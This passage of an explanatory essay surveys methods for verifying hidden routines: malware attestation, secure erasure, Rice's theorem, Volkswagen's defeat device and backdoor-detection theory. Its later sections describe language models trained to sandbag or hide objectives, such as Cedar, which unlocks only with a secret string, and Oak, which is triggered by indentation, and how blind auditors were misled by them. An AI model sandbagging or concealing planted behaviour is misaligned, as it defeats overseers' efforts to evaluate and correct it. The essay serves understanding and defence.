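A full pass would certainly have found the malware if it had stayed in place. Seven passes bring its chance of escape below 0.1%. *Remote Attestation* (2021), a literature review, explains that if the malware can also find out which blocks the device has already read, it only has to survive the first read. It then moves into that block and is safe for the rest of the pass. SMARM therefore stores the reading order in a protected part of the device that malware can't read, and the verifier has to trust that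 part before the check begins.

A clean pass also doesn't cover the time until the next check. *On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation* (2020), whose title abbreviates "time of check to time of use," considers malware that arrives after one check and leaves before the next. Repeated checks can catch all of it only if the gaps between them are too short for even the fastest malware. The paper concludes that checking this often is impractical because it leaves the device too little time for its work. The first charity's script could escape detection this way, since it needs to be there for only a few seconds each night.

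### Proofs that spread an error

With probabilistically checkable proofs, which Stiennon listed among the tools for checking chip designs, a few random reads have a good chance of exposing any false claim. This seems to contradict the earlier counting, but it works because the prover has to write the proof in an encoding that spreads each error over a large part of the text.

For a 20-bit message, one encoding used for this purpose has 2²⁰ (1,048,576) entries, one for each way to choose some of the bits. Each entry records whether the chosen bits contain an odd number of ones. If two messages differ in even one bit, their encodings differ in exactly half of the entries, so ten random reads would miss the difference about once in a thousand times. A cheat could write down entries that don't encode any message, so the verifier also has to check that the entries are consistent with each other.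 For instance, the entries for two choices determine the entry for the bits that belong to exactly one of them.

The diagonal argument doesn't apply here because it needs a second agent that differs from the first at only one address, and any two valid encodings differ at two or more.

Ateniese and colleagues use a related method to protect stored files against small losses. In one of their examples, the customer divides a file into groups of 100 blocks and adds eight check blocks to each group, so it can restore any eight that go missing. The storage company can do lasting damage only by destroying at least nine blocks in the same group. The customer shuffles and encrypts the check blocks so that the company can't tell which blocks belong together. To do lasting damage, the company would then have to destroy so many blocks that random reads would probably expose it. They report that, with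 reasonable settings, this reduces the chance of undetected damage from about one in 100 to one in 10 billion.

But the customer encodes its own file before handing it over, so it knows what the file should contain. The second charity has to rely on an encoding that the first charity made. If the first charity encodes its main computer's memory but leaves out the computer that runs the script, the encoding is valid and every read of it is clean. A first charity with no script could supply the same encoding. The diagonal argument then applies again, with the unread address now outside the encoded memory.

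### Plus and quus

A well-known argument in philosophy also starts from a rule that fits every case so far and differs in the next one. Saul Kripke drew it from Wittgenstein's later work in a 1982 book, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* sets it out in detail. Imagine somebody who has never added a number as large as 57. Asked for 68 + 57, she answers 125. A sceptic tells her that she should have answered 5, because by "plus" she has always meant "quus":

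$$x \oplus y = \begin{cases} x+y & \text{if } x,y<57\\ 5 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

All her past answers fit both rules. Sider's *Kripke on Wittgenstein* quotes Kripke as writing, "In the past I gave myself only a finite number of examples". Quus corresponds to the second agent, and 68 + 57 to the unread address. If she replies that she is disposed to give the right sum for larger numbers too, the sceptic switches to a rule that differs from addition only for numbers too large for her to add in a lifetime. Baker and colleagues similarly put their strings where a machine cannot reach them within its time limit.

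The sceptic's conclusion is much stronger than theirs. The content of address *a* is a fact whether or not anybody reads it, and one more query would reveal it. Kripke's sceptic grants her perfect memory and calculation, and argues that even an omniscient being would find no fact about her that makes it true that she meant plus. *Kripke's Wittgenstein's Skepticism about Rules and Meaning* (2024) defends this as the standard interpretation, on which the sceptic talks about what she can know only as a vivid way of denying that there is any fact to know.

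The philosopher Hannah Ginsborg, whom that chapter criticises, thinks the argument contains a genuine step about knowledge, like Descartes's doubt whether he is awake. On her reading, the speaker doesn't know that she meant plus, because no evidence she could get would rule out quus. The verifier's situation is closer to this, but the verifier of a finite memory could get the missing evidence by reading the remaining addresses.

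The second charity can also ignore most of the sceptic's question. If the program returns 5 for 68 + 57, the payment is the same whether the program is adding badly or quadding correctly. Meaning matters only for the covering note, where "half the cost" has to apply to costs that neither charity has encountered yet. They could define the phrase by a procedure, such as counting out coins into two equal piles, but the sceptic can reply that "count" may have meant "quount" all along. The charities don't need to answer him before they dig a well, as long as they agree on which payments would break the promise.

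## A device made to fill its whole memory

A real device answers queries itself, so if it holds a hidden routine, it can answer from a clean copy of its memory. The verifier can get around this by making the device fill its memory with something else instead of searching for the routine.

Perito and Tsudik (2010), in *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure*, proposed a protocol that does this. They had cheap devices such as wireless sensors in mind, which an operator wants to clean before installing new software. For a device with *n* bits of writable memory, a proof of secure erasure and the installation that follows take four steps:

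1. The verifier sends *n* random bits, and the device writes them over everything in its memory.
2. The device sends the *n* bits back, and the verifier compares them with the originals.
3. The verifier sends the new program.
4. The device confirms that the program arrived.

The device has to receive the last random bit before it returns the first. Otherwise it could send each bit straight back and store nothing.

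If the first charity's payments ran on such a device, the second charity could erase it this way and then install the March program. The second charity wouldn't learn whether the cancelling script had ever been there, but it would know that the script was gone. The diagonal argument still applies, so the verifier has to see every address.

### Why a hidden routine has no room

Suppose the device keeps *h* bits for a hidden routine. That leaves *n* − *h* bits for the random data. When the last random bit has arrived, those *n* − *h* bits can be in at most 2ⁿ⁻ʰ different states. The device's reply depends only on its state, so it has at most 2ⁿ⁻ʰ different replies. The verifier picked one of 2ⁿ equally likely strings, and each reply is correct for only one of them. Therefore

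$$P(\text{pass}) \le \frac{2^{\,n-h}}{2^{\,n}} = 2^{-h}.$$

For example, if a device has three bits of memory and reserves one, the remaining two bits have only four states for eight possible strings, so the device passes at most half the time. Making random choices doesn't raise this limit, because the limit holds however those choices turn out.

The argument holds however much computing power the device has. Compression doesn't help, because there are more possible strings than memory states. A device hiding *h* bits can do no better than store *n* − *h* bits of the string and guess the rest, which succeeds with probability exactly 2⁻ʰ. If it hides 16 bytes, or 128 bits, it passes with probability at most 2⁻¹²⁸, or about 3 in 10³⁹. A device hiding one bit can pass half the time, but the verifier can repeat the test with fresh data, and ten runs reduce the chance to 1 in 1,024.

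With random reads, a small routine was hard to find in a large memory. When the device must fill its whole memory, the result does not depend on the memory's size, although a larger memory takes longer to fill.

### The program that returns the data

Some program has to receive the random bits and send them back, and the device can't overwrite that program while using it. Perito and Tsudik put it in read-only memory, which other software on the device can read but not change. The protocol therefore shows that nothing is left except the read-only program, whose contents the verifier must already know. On their test sensor, the program took 11,314 bytes, but the processor could lock only 4 KB against changes. They expected careful optimisation to make the program smaller.

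The program also needed 200 bytes of working memory, which the random data didn't fill. If *s* bits go untested in this way, the bound weakens to 2⁻⁽ʰ⁻ˢ⁾, which rules out nothing when *h* is *s* or less. A 16-byte routine could in principle fit in the 200 bytes. Perito and Tsudik reply that a device needs this space to run the protocol, so it can't also use it for storage. As a safer option, they suggest making the device return its working memory too. The contents depend only on what the verifier sent, so the verifier can calculate what they should be.

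Another option is to do without read-only memory and have the device return the program too, much as a quine prints its own text. Perito and Tsudik credit this idea to Gratzer and Naccache, who showed that it worked on an 8-bit Motorola chip with a very simple instruction set. It is harder to justify on a machine with a richer instruction set. The program's text isn't random, so a shorter program might reproduce it and leave space for something else.

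### Sending less data

The basic protocol is slow. The test sensor had 644 KB of writable memory and a radio that transferred about 11,000 bytes per second, so the random data took 59 seconds to arrive. Sending it back at the same speed would take another 59 seconds.

Perito and Tsudik shorten the reply by having the device return a short value computed from the data. They use a message authentication code, a kind of checksum that also needs a key, and make the last bits of the random data the key. The device can't start the calculation until it has the key, so it has to store everything that came before. With an ordinary checksum, it could update the result as the bits arrived and throw the bits away. The calculation took between 28 and 95 seconds, depending on which of three codes the device used. At the measured radio speed, only the fastest code saved time over sending all the data back.

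The short reply also makes the guarantee depend on the code being cryptographically strong, an assumption the 2⁻ʰ bound did not need.

They found a second saving in the installation step. The verifier can encrypt the new program and send it instead of most of the random data. Without the key, the encrypted program looks random to the device, so it fills the memory just as well. After the device passes the test, the verifier reveals the key and the device decrypts the program in place.

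A third saving brings back the weakness of random reads, because the device computes the code over only a random tenth of its memory (512 of 5,120 blocks). By the paper's formula, the chance of finding malicious content is 99.4% if it fills 51 blocks (the paper gives 99.94%, apparently a slip), but about 10% if it fills one.

Even with such savings, erasure proofs still took considerable time and energy on older sensors, according to Karame and Li (2015) in *Secure erasure and code update in legacy sensors*.

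The verifier can also send a short seed and have the device compute enough data from it to fill the memory. The counting argument no longer works in this case, because a device could keep only the seed and recompute whatever the verifier asked for. Designers therefore choose data that takes a long time to recompute. In one family of protocols, the device calculates a label for each point in a large network, where each label depends on earlier ones. A device that has discarded some labels may have to recalculate a long chain of them to answer a query.

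The share of memory this secures depends on the network. Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues (2024) report in *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* that the proof for one earlier protocol covered only 1/32 of the memory. On the 644 KB sensor, that would leave about 624 KB in which a hidden routine might survive. They designed a network that the device can label with almost no extra working space, and proved that this network secures all but a small proportion of the memory.

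### Timed checksums

A verifier can also use timing instead of random data. In SWATT, which Seshadri and colleagues introduced in 2004, the device computes a checksum of its existing memory, reading it in an order derived from the verifier's random seed. The verifier checks the result and times the reply.

Malware that has replaced part of the memory can keep a copy of the original content elsewhere. But the order of the reads is unpredictable, so the malware has to check each address to determine whether to use the copy. Suppose an uninfected device needs 20 instructions per read and the check adds two. The infected device then takes 10% longer, and over millions of reads the verifier can measure the difference.

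This lets the verifier check a device without erasing it, and the messages are short. In *RealSWATT*, Surminski, Niesler and colleagues later adapted the method to devices that must meet real-time deadlines, such as factory and medical equipment.

Researchers have defeated several timing-based schemes, including SWATT. The designers had good reasons to think their checksum code was fast, but no proof that nobody could write faster code. An attacker who speeds up the calculation by 10% has time for the extra check in the example above.

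Verifiers must also allow for normal variation in timing. Gligor and Woo (2019), in *Establishing Software Root of Trust Unconditionally*, report that earlier schemes allowed between 0.2% and 2.6% of the running time. For a checksum that takes 745 seconds on a 1 GHz processor, even 0.2% comes to about 1.5 seconds, or 1.5 billion clock cycles that an attacker could use.

### "All and only" the chosen content

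Gligor and Woo aim to replace the designers' confidence in their code with a proof. They want to establish a root of trust, a starting state on which the security of everything else can depend. If the test succeeds, the system contains "all and only" the content that the verifier chose, and the verifier's program starts running in that state. For the device under test, this covers the completeness claim and also the identity claim at the moment the program starts.

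The guarantee is called unconditional because it requires no secret keys or trusted chips and holds however much computing power the attacker has. The verifier still needs true random numbers and a correct specification of the hardware.

#### A calculation with no room to spare

The verifier first has the device load the chosen content, including filler for any unused memory. It then sends *k* random numbers *r*₀, …, *r*ₖ₋₁ and one more, *x*, all smaller than a large prime *p*. If the memory contains the words *v*₀, …, *v*_d, the device must return

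$$H(v)=\sum_{i=0}^{d}(v_i\oplus s_i)\,x^i \bmod p,\qquad s_i=\sum_{j=0}^{k-1}r_j\,(i+1)^j \bmod p.$$

The symbol ⊕ means that the device compares two numbers bit by bit and writes a 1 wherever they differ. Gligor and Woo call *H* a randomised polynomial. The *k* random numbers generate a different mask *sᵢ* for every word of memory, and any *k* of the masks are independent.

Suppose that *p* = 31, the memory holds the three words 6, 1 and 4, and the verifier sends *r*₀ = 3, *r*₁ = 5 and *x* = 2. The masks are 8, 13 and 18, and the masked words are 14, 12 and 22. The sum 14 + 12 × 2 + 22 × 4 is 126, and the answer is the remainder when 126 is divided by 31, which is 2. If malware had changed the middle word from 1 to 0, the answer would have been 4.

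The device evaluates the polynomial by Horner's rule, which works from the highest term down. In the example, it computes (22 × 2 + 12) × 2 + 14, so it never computes a power of *x*. Faster methods exist for arithmetic with remainders if memory use doesn't matter. Gligor and Woo prove that on their model of a computer, Horner's rule is the only optimal method for minimising both time and memory.

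Their program for *H* has 14 instructions and needs *k* + 8 words of data, so its memory and running time are

$$m = k+22 \text{ words},\qquad t=(6k-4)\,6d \text{ instructions}.$$

For *k* = 16, that is 38 words of memory and 552 instructions for each word checked. Even if an attacker rewrites the program after seeing the random numbers, or guesses the answer, the probability of returning the right answer with less memory or in less time is at most 3/*p*. With 32-bit words, *p* is about two billion, so the bound is roughly 1.4 in a billion.

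Both limits are necessary because spare memory could hold a hidden routine, and spare time would let the device run or conceal it. The registers, a few storage locations inside the processor, could also provide space, so the verifier chooses *k* large enough for the random numbers to fill them.

#### Interrupts and other devices

A correct answer on time doesn't by itself show that the device is safe afterwards. Malware could schedule an interrupt, a signal that makes the processor stop its current work and run other code, for just after the reply. The device therefore has to switch interrupts off before the calculation starts. But the verifier can only be sure that it did so if nothing interrupted the instructions that switch them off, which looks circular. Gligor and Woo solve this by including those instructions and the resulting settings in the content that *H* covers. If the device skips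 an instruction, either the content changes or the calculation exceeds its limits. A deviation goes unnoticed with probability at most 6/*p*.

A computer also contains smaller computers, such as the controllers for its disk and network card. If the verifier checked them one after another, an infected controller could reinfect one that had already passed. A fast controller could also help a slow one with its calculation. The verifier therefore tests all of them at once and sets the lengths of the calculations so that they finish at almost the same time. With *c* devices, malware survives with probability at most 9*c*/*p*. For 16 devices, this is below 2⁻²³ with 32-bit words and below 2⁻⁵⁵ with 64-bit words. Running the test a second time squares the probability.

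The polynomial doesn't quite cover every bit, because *p* is smaller than the largest number a word can hold. The verifier covers the rest with an ordinary checksum over the complete words. It no longer needs to time the device, since no malware remains to falsify the result.

#### From instructions to seconds

Gligor and Woo measured the calculation on a small computer with a 1 GHz ARM processor and 512 MB of main memory. The last row of the table shows Pioneer, an earlier timed checksum that Gligor and three other researchers had run on the same hardware.

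| Calculation over 512 MB | Time |
|---|---|
| Polynomial with fixed coefficients | 11.7 seconds |
| Randomised polynomial, *k* = 4 | 67.8 seconds |
| Randomised polynomial, *k* = 64 | about 700 seconds |
| Pioneer checksum | 745 to 768 seconds |

These measurements cover only the polynomial, so they don't test the whole protocol against an attacker. They also show how much the verifier has to know about the hardware. At one instruction per clock cycle, the formula gives about 300 seconds for *k* = 64, less than half the measured time, so a verifier that relied on the formula alone would reject every honest device. One reason for the gap is that the processor has no division instruction and has to divide in software.

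The specification must also cover caches, the small, fast memories that hold copies of recently used data. Switching them off slowed the calculation 53-fold. If the verifier based its time limit on empty caches, malware could gain time by filling them in advance, so the device has to disable or clear them as a verified part of the protocol. The specification must list every place that can store data, which on this small computer meant the main memory, another 64 KB of fast memory and 5,548 control registers.

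The proofs are hard for an outsider to judge. *Establishing software root of trust unconditionally* (2019), a blog post about the paper, reports that the paper won a best paper award, but the blogger admits that a non-expert can't easily follow the arguments, let alone evaluate them.

### Testing it on a real board

According to its designers, *TRUSTCHECKPOINTS* is the first working system to use Gligor and Woo's approach. On an ordinary ARM board, it checks 192 KB of fast memory in about ten seconds by going over it 500 times. Malware can't stay in that memory during a pass without making the answer wrong, so it has to keep moving to slower memory and back. If this adds a tenth of a microsecond to each pass, the total delay after 500 passes is 50 microseconds, which a timer accurate to one microsecond can detect. In the designers' tests, the system almost always caught malware consisting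 of a single instruction and rarely raised a false alarm.

However, the normal running time comes from measurements, not from the proof. The owner runs the calculation 50 to 100 times on a clean reference device and treats later runs as suspicious if their times differ too much. Heat alone can slow a run by tens of milliseconds, hundreds of times the delay in the example above, so the designers recommend a fixed clock speed, a heatsink and regular recalibration. They also have to trust or switch off every component that can access memory without going through the processor. The designers' results are good evidence that the method can work on real hardware, but an attack they didn't try might cause a smaller delay.

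### Help from another machine

Perito and Tsudik's protocol relies on the isolation assumption, that the device gets no help from any other machine during the test, and doesn't need precise timing. If the first charity's device could reach a laptop, it could send the random bits there as they arrived, fetch them back for the reply, and leave its own memory untouched. The 2⁻ʰ bound would still hold, but for the two machines together.

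The verifier could put the device in a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals. Perito and Tsudik suggest jamming all other radio traffic. Trujillo-Rasua (2019), in *Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers*, objects that attackers can get around jamming, which may also be illegal on some radio bands.

He proposes to let the attacker read, block and alter messages, but only from a minimum distance. He proves that if that distance is zero, no protocol can work under the usual assumptions, because an attacker right next to the verifier can pose as the device. For any distance above zero, some protocol works. The verifier sends short challenges and measures how long the replies take. Radio signals travel about 300 metres in a microsecond, so a reply that arrives within a microsecond of the challenge must come from at most 150 metres away.

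Trujillo-Rasua's model treats messages as abstract symbols, so it can't express how much memory a cheating device keeps or how often it succeeds. Bursuc and colleagues found an attack on his protocol that his analysis in this model had missed. They then proposed three protocols, with proofs that include both quantities. In the simplest, the verifier fills the device with random data as before, but then asks for randomly chosen blocks one at a time and sets a time limit for each. A distant helper can communicate with the device throughout the test but can't deliver a missing block within the limit. Payment cards already use timed exchanges of 32-bit messages, so such short time limits seem practical.

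Random sampling gives a weaker guarantee for small routines. A device that is missing one block out of 5,120 and can't guess its contents passes 460 rounds 91% of the time. A hidden 16-byte routine fits in one block, whereas under full isolation it would have escaped detection with probability at most 2⁻¹²⁸.

Gligor and Woo also rely on timing here. Their verifier connects directly to the computer, without going through any component it hasn't checked yet. A calculation that lasts 700 seconds gives a remote helper plenty of time, so they also describe a version that divides the memory into segments and tests them in random order. In the slides for their talk, they add that each segment's calculation should take much less time than sending a message to a remote attacker and getting a reply.

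### Who supplies the device

All these results, like the odds for random reads, depend on the verifier knowing how much memory the device has. A device with *u* undeclared bits of memory can hide up to *u* bits of content and pass every time. An undeclared processor inside the same case could also help it, and would be close enough to meet any time limit based on distance.

The researchers can reasonably set this problem aside, because they want to protect a device's owner from malicious software. Perito and Tsudik assume that the attacker can't change the hardware, and say that no software check could work otherwise. *TRUSTCHECKPOINTS* assumes that the verifier has the device in its possession. But the first charity owns its computer and could have added a memory chip before the second charity arrived.

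The second charity would do better to buy the device, fill its memory, install the March program and keep the device in its own office. It could then be confident that the device was running only the March program, so a proof about that program's text would apply to what the device does. But the payment order still has to travel from the device to the bank, and a script on another computer could cancel it on the way.

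## A program disclosed in full that still hides a routine

Suppose the second charity owns the device, has filled its memory and has read every line of the program it installed. Nothing else on the device can run. The charity still has to work out what the program will do, because the program could contain a hidden routine that the charity read but did not recognise.

Rice's theorem (1953) rules out a tool that takes any program and reports whether it behaves as promised. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, states the theorem for any property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack. No algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program has such a property.

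The proof is short. Suppose there is a checker that always gives the right answer. Take one program that keeps its promises, called Good, and one that doesn't, called Bad. Now write a program X that does the following with any message it receives:

1. It reconstructs its own text by quining.
2. It runs the checker on that text.
3. If the checker's answer is "keeps its promises", X does what Bad would do with the message. Otherwise, X does what Good would do.

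If the checker approves X, then X behaves like Bad. If the checker rejects X, then X behaves like Good. The checker is wrong either way, so it can't exist. This is another diagonal argument, and it works for any property of behaviour that separates some Good from some Bad, but not for properties of the text. For example, a checker can decide whether a program has more than 100 lines, because X can't change its own length in step 3.

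The contradiction also depends on the checker giving a verdict on X. A checker that may answer "can't tell" can give that answer for X and still be right about every program it does judge. For example, it could search for a proof of limited length that the program keeps its promises, accept the program if it finds one, and refuse it otherwise. If the proof system is sound, this checker never accepts a bad program, but it refuses some good ones. The theorem also doesn't rule out a proof about one particular program. The March program is short, and once somebody removes the line about the first of March, a proof that it pays its half might take a few minutes.

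Real computers have finite memories, so a verifier could in principle check every state a device can reach. But 300 bits already have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ states, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Gumbau Mezquita points out that checking a fixed finite system is still intractable in the worst case. He concludes that nobody can certify that a general AI system will stay safe as it rewrites itself. The theorem seems to support the narrower claim that no single method can give the right verdict on all such systems, so a particular system could still come with a proof of its safety.

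### Finding a trigger and ruling one out

Suppose the program contains this line: "If the payment reference is an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, keep the money." The second charity has read the line and understands every word. The line can take effect only if Goldbach's conjecture is false, and mathematicians have been trying to prove the conjecture since 1742 without success.

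Anyone who finds a trigger can show it to others, who can confirm it by trying all the smaller primes. But if no trigger exists, trying more numbers will never prove that. The charity could solve the problem by limiting references to twelve digits, since a computer can check all of those.

A similar search works for any program. The verifier runs the program for one step on the first input, then for two steps on each of the first two inputs, then for three steps on each of the first three, and so on. If some input makes the program break a promise by a visible act, such as cancelling a payment, the search will eventually find it. But no search can confirm, for every program without such an input, that none exists. If one could, running both searches side by side until one finished would give the verifier the checker that Rice's theorem rules out.

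### Volkswagen's acoustic condition

Car regulators had to look for a hidden routine without seeing the code. In a standard emissions test, a car stands on rollers in a laboratory while its wheels follow a published speed profile. The American city test lasts 1,877 seconds and covers 17.77 km. Volkswagen's engine software could detect such tests, and it kept some emission controls fully active only while the car appeared to be undergoing one. *How They Did It* (Contag, Li and colleagues, 2017) explains how the software worked.

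Volkswagen had a reason to relax the controls on the road. Feeding exhaust gas back into the engine reduces nitrogen oxides but produces more soot, which wears out the particulate filter. According to a legal complaint by New York State, the filter would have lasted only 50,000 miles in normal use, but the rules required 120,000. With the controls relaxed, some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

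When the engine started, the software set a variable to "test" if the temperatures and air pressure were within broad limits. It then tracked how far the car had travelled. The firmware, the software stored in the engine's control unit, held several pairs of curves. Each pair gave the smallest and largest distance a car could have covered at each moment of a particular official test. Once the car's distance fell outside every pair, the software switched to its road settings.

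The routine could be crude because if it misclassified an ordinary drive as a test, the car only ran cleanly for a while and the filter wore a little faster. Only misclassifying a test as an ordinary drive could expose it. Some versions from December 2014 also counted a steering wheel turn of more than 20 degrees for about a second as evidence that the car was not undergoing certain tests, since a car on rollers doesn't need to steer.

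Volkswagen knew the tests in advance, but it couldn't stop researchers from measuring its cars' emissions on the road. In spring 2013, a team from West Virginia University did this with diesel cars. Its report, published in May 2014, showed that two Volkswagens emitted far more nitrogen oxides than the laboratory limit allowed. California's regulator investigated, and on 18 September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency formally accused Volkswagen of cheating. The measurements showed that the cars behaved differently on the road, but nobody outside the company had yet worked out how the software did it.

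#### Reading the firmware

The routine would have been hard to recognise from the code. Bosch, which made the control unit and wrote its software, called the variable the "customer-specific acoustic condition". In one version of Bosch's documentation, the diagram that defines it is on page 3,102 of 8,771. A regulator who reached that page would have found what looked like a noise setting, and a comparison between the distance travelled and stored curves. To see the purpose, the regulator would have had to plot those curves next to the official test cycles.

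Contag and colleagues wrote a program, CurveDiff, that automates this comparison. It looks for places where the firmware reads two curves at the same point in time and checks whether the distance lies between them. It then compares the curves with known tests. It finished analyzing 924 firmware images, typically in less than two minutes each, and flagged 406 as containing the routine. In 73 of those, the manufacturer had set the numbers so that no drive could match a test, which means the same code could be active in one car and disabled in another.

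CurveDiff finds routines of the kind its designers already understood. It would have missed the routine they found by hand in the Fiat 500X, because that routine has no curves. The car's software cleans a nitrogen oxide trap less often once the engine has run for 26 minutes and 40 seconds, about as long as a standard test takes.

American law also requires a manufacturer to list every "auxiliary emission control device" in a car, justify it, and name the parameters it senses, according to a briefing by ICCT (2016), a research organisation that studies transport emissions. Submitting the list amounts to claiming, with legal force, that it is complete.

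But disclosure doesn't settle whether a device is allowed. After the scandal, the British, German and French governments tested almost 150 diesel models on the road, and about 90% exceeded the limit they had met in the laboratory. An article from the University of Michigan reports that the manufacturers mostly defended their devices as legally exempt and didn't try to hide them.

### When an efficient check exists

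Researchers in machine learning call a planted change that takes effect only on certain inputs a backdoor. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, ask when a defender with the complete code can catch one in the act. They define a game for functions that output 0 or 1:

1. The attacker chooses a probability distribution *D* over inputs and an honest function *f* from an agreed class.
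2. Chance picks the trigger *x*\* from *D*.
3. The attacker chooses a second function *f*\* from the same class that gives a different output at the trigger but almost nowhere else:

$$P_{x\sim D}\big(f^*(x)\neq f(x)\big)\le\varepsilon,\qquad f^*(x^*)\neq f(x^*).$$

4. The defender receives either *f* with a random input or *f*\* with the trigger, with equal probability, and has to determine which.

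So the defender only has to judge one input at a time, before the program acts on it. The attacker has to work with a trigger it didn't choose. For example, suppose the class contains the functions that output 1 on a single input and 0 everywhere else. If the attacker knew the trigger in advance, it could start with the function that outputs 1 on the trigger and then move the 1 to a random input. The defender would see an ordinary function from the class and an ordinary input, and could only guess.

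#### Relearning the function

If the defender has unlimited computing time, its chances depend on how flexible the class is. The usual measure is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs on which the class can produce every possible pattern of 0s and 1s. Rules of the form "pay if the cost is below a certain limit" have VC dimension 1. Given a cheap well and an expensive one, no such rule pays only for the expensive one. If the class has VC dimension *d*, the defender's best guaranteed chance of winning is

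$$\max\left(\tfrac12,\ 1-\Theta(d\varepsilon)\right),$$

where Θ stands for a constant factor. The defender therefore wins almost always if ε is much smaller than 1/*d*.

The defender relearns the function. It collects the suspect function's outputs on random inputs, uses them to predict the output on the given input, and compares the prediction with the actual output. Each sample has to be small enough that it probably contains no altered output. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and takes a majority vote. If *d* = 10 and ε is one in a million, the defender wins the game more than 99.9% of the time with samples of about 200,000 inputs and enough votes. A backdoor that changes so few outputs makes the function unusual for its class, and the relearned versions don't reproduce the unusual behavior.

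This general method can take exponential time. Christiano and colleagues prove that a fast version exists whenever a fast algorithm can learn the class from examples. For programs in general, represented as logic circuits of moderate size, they prove that no fast defence is possible if certain cryptographic tools exist. One of these is an obfuscator that rewrites circuits so that nobody can efficiently tell which of two circuits with the same behaviour was the original. Their attacker starts with a circuit whose outputs look random without its secret key, flips the output at the trigger, and obfuscates the result. The original key would make the flip easy to detect, but an efficient defender that has only the whole obfuscated circuit and the trigger can do hardly better than guess, because the correct output would have looked just as random.

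Inspecting a model is even harder without a suspicious input to examine. In 2022, Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient inspection of a machine-learning model's parameters can detect certain planted behaviours.

#### Counting questions in a decision tree

Decision trees are much easier to defend. A decision tree applies yes-or-no tests to its input, each of which may depend on the earlier results, and then outputs 0 or 1. If all inputs are equally likely, the defender only has to count the tests the tree applies to the given input and reject if there are too many.

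To see why, suppose each question concerns one bit and no path repeats a bit. Each answer fits half of the inputs, so a path with *k* questions covers a fraction 2⁻ᵏ of them. Let the trigger's path have *k* questions in the honest tree and *m* in the altered tree. The trees disagree on every input that follows both of these paths, a fraction of at least 2⁻⁽ᵏ⁺ᵐ⁾. If ε = 2⁻⁶⁰, then *k* + *m* must be at least 60, so at least one of the paths has 30 or more questions. In an honest tree with 1,000 endpoints, fewer than one in a million random inputs follow a path that long. A defender that rejects any input whose path reaches 30 questions therefore rarely misses the trigger and rarely raises a false alarm.

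Christiano and colleagues call this defence mechanistic because it is based on how the program reached its output. They caution that similar ideas can fail elsewhere. Thomas Read found a logical formula that differs from a simple one on a single input. When the inputs are random, every gate in the formula receives every combination of inputs at least an eighth of the time, so a monitor that checks for unusual combinations would miss that input. Rewriting the formula in an equivalent form makes the rare condition visible.

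These results assume a random trigger, which is the main reason not to rely on them against a determined discloser, who can choose the trigger as Volkswagen did. Whether a trigger is rare also depends on *D*. A regulator who sampled only official tests never saw the dirty settings, but drivers used them every day. Christiano and colleagues are interested in AI systems that might cooperate in training and stop afterwards, and they acknowledge that nothing makes the trigger random in that case either. They are also wary of relearning there, since a similar learning process would have produced the hidden behaviour.

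### Auditing models that hide something

Even when everyone can read a language model's parameters, nobody fully understands them. In 2025, Marks and colleagues had investigators audit a language model with a hidden objective without telling them what the objective was. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) built on the idea of a blind audit in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* by adding harmless models meant to look suspicious.

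A model sandbags if it hides its abilities during a test. One team of three or four prepared five models, two of which sandbagged. Cedar imitated a much weaker model unless its input began with a secret string. Oak underperformed on hacking exercises when its tool description was indented by the usual four spaces, and did its best when the indentation was two. Some of the harmless models had odd habits, such as using double negatives or suddenly switching languages.

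A second team of three or four people received the models' parameters and test transcripts. They had 160 person-hours to question the models and examine their internal activity, and then another 80 in which they could also train them. These are the probabilities of sandbagging that they gave:

| Model | Truth | Before training access | After training access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbags on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
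| Oak | Sandbags on hacking exercises | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless | 95% | 95% |

After the first phase, the auditors had classified only Oak correctly, and they named Cedar as the one model fit for deployment. Training access raised their score to two out of five. Later analysis suggests that training Oak on the hacking exercises would have exposed it, but the auditors didn't have time to do this. One team's results on five models can't establish a general success rate, but the audit shows that looking for odd behavior can mislead auditors. Cedar seemed normal because its makers had trained it on the outputs of a genuinely weak model.

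In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) automated the auditor to run many more trials. They trained 56 models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a country, and not to admit to it. An investigating model found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs when it could only chat. It succeeded in 58% with its best tool, which used another model to write varied openings for the audited model to continue. Tools that examined the audited model's internal activity did worse than this tool.

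The investigator was a small model, so a stronger one might find more. On the other hand, it could make ten guesses per run, and every model it examined had a planted behaviour, so the experiment couldn't measure false accusations. The success rate also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. With the best tool, the investigator succeeded in more than 80% of runs on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, but the tool helped much less with models that had learned from demonstrations.

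A newer method starts by comparing a model's internal features with those of a panel of reference models. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which the method found features that plainly corresponded to the planted objectives, including the promotion of an invented brand of mousse. But it found them by contrasting transcripts that displayed the objective with transcripts that didn't. An auditor who doesn't know what triggers the hidden behaviour has no such transcripts.

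### Removing a routine without finding it

Taylor and colleagues had more success removing the sandbagging. Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored both sandbagging models' full performance on that kind of test. The same training sometimes improved harmless models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. Auditors who only want to know what a model can do don't need to know whether it was sandbagging. But the researchers warn that sandbagging may be harder to remove from models that do it for their own reasons than from models with a simple password.

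Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, prove that for certain tasks a backdoor can be removed without being detected. They compare this to washing one's hands, which removes unseen germs and does no harm if there are none. In their example, a tax authority buys a model to flag fraudulent returns. The seller could plant a backdoor and charge tax evaders for small changes, such as abbreviating an address differently, that get their returns approved.

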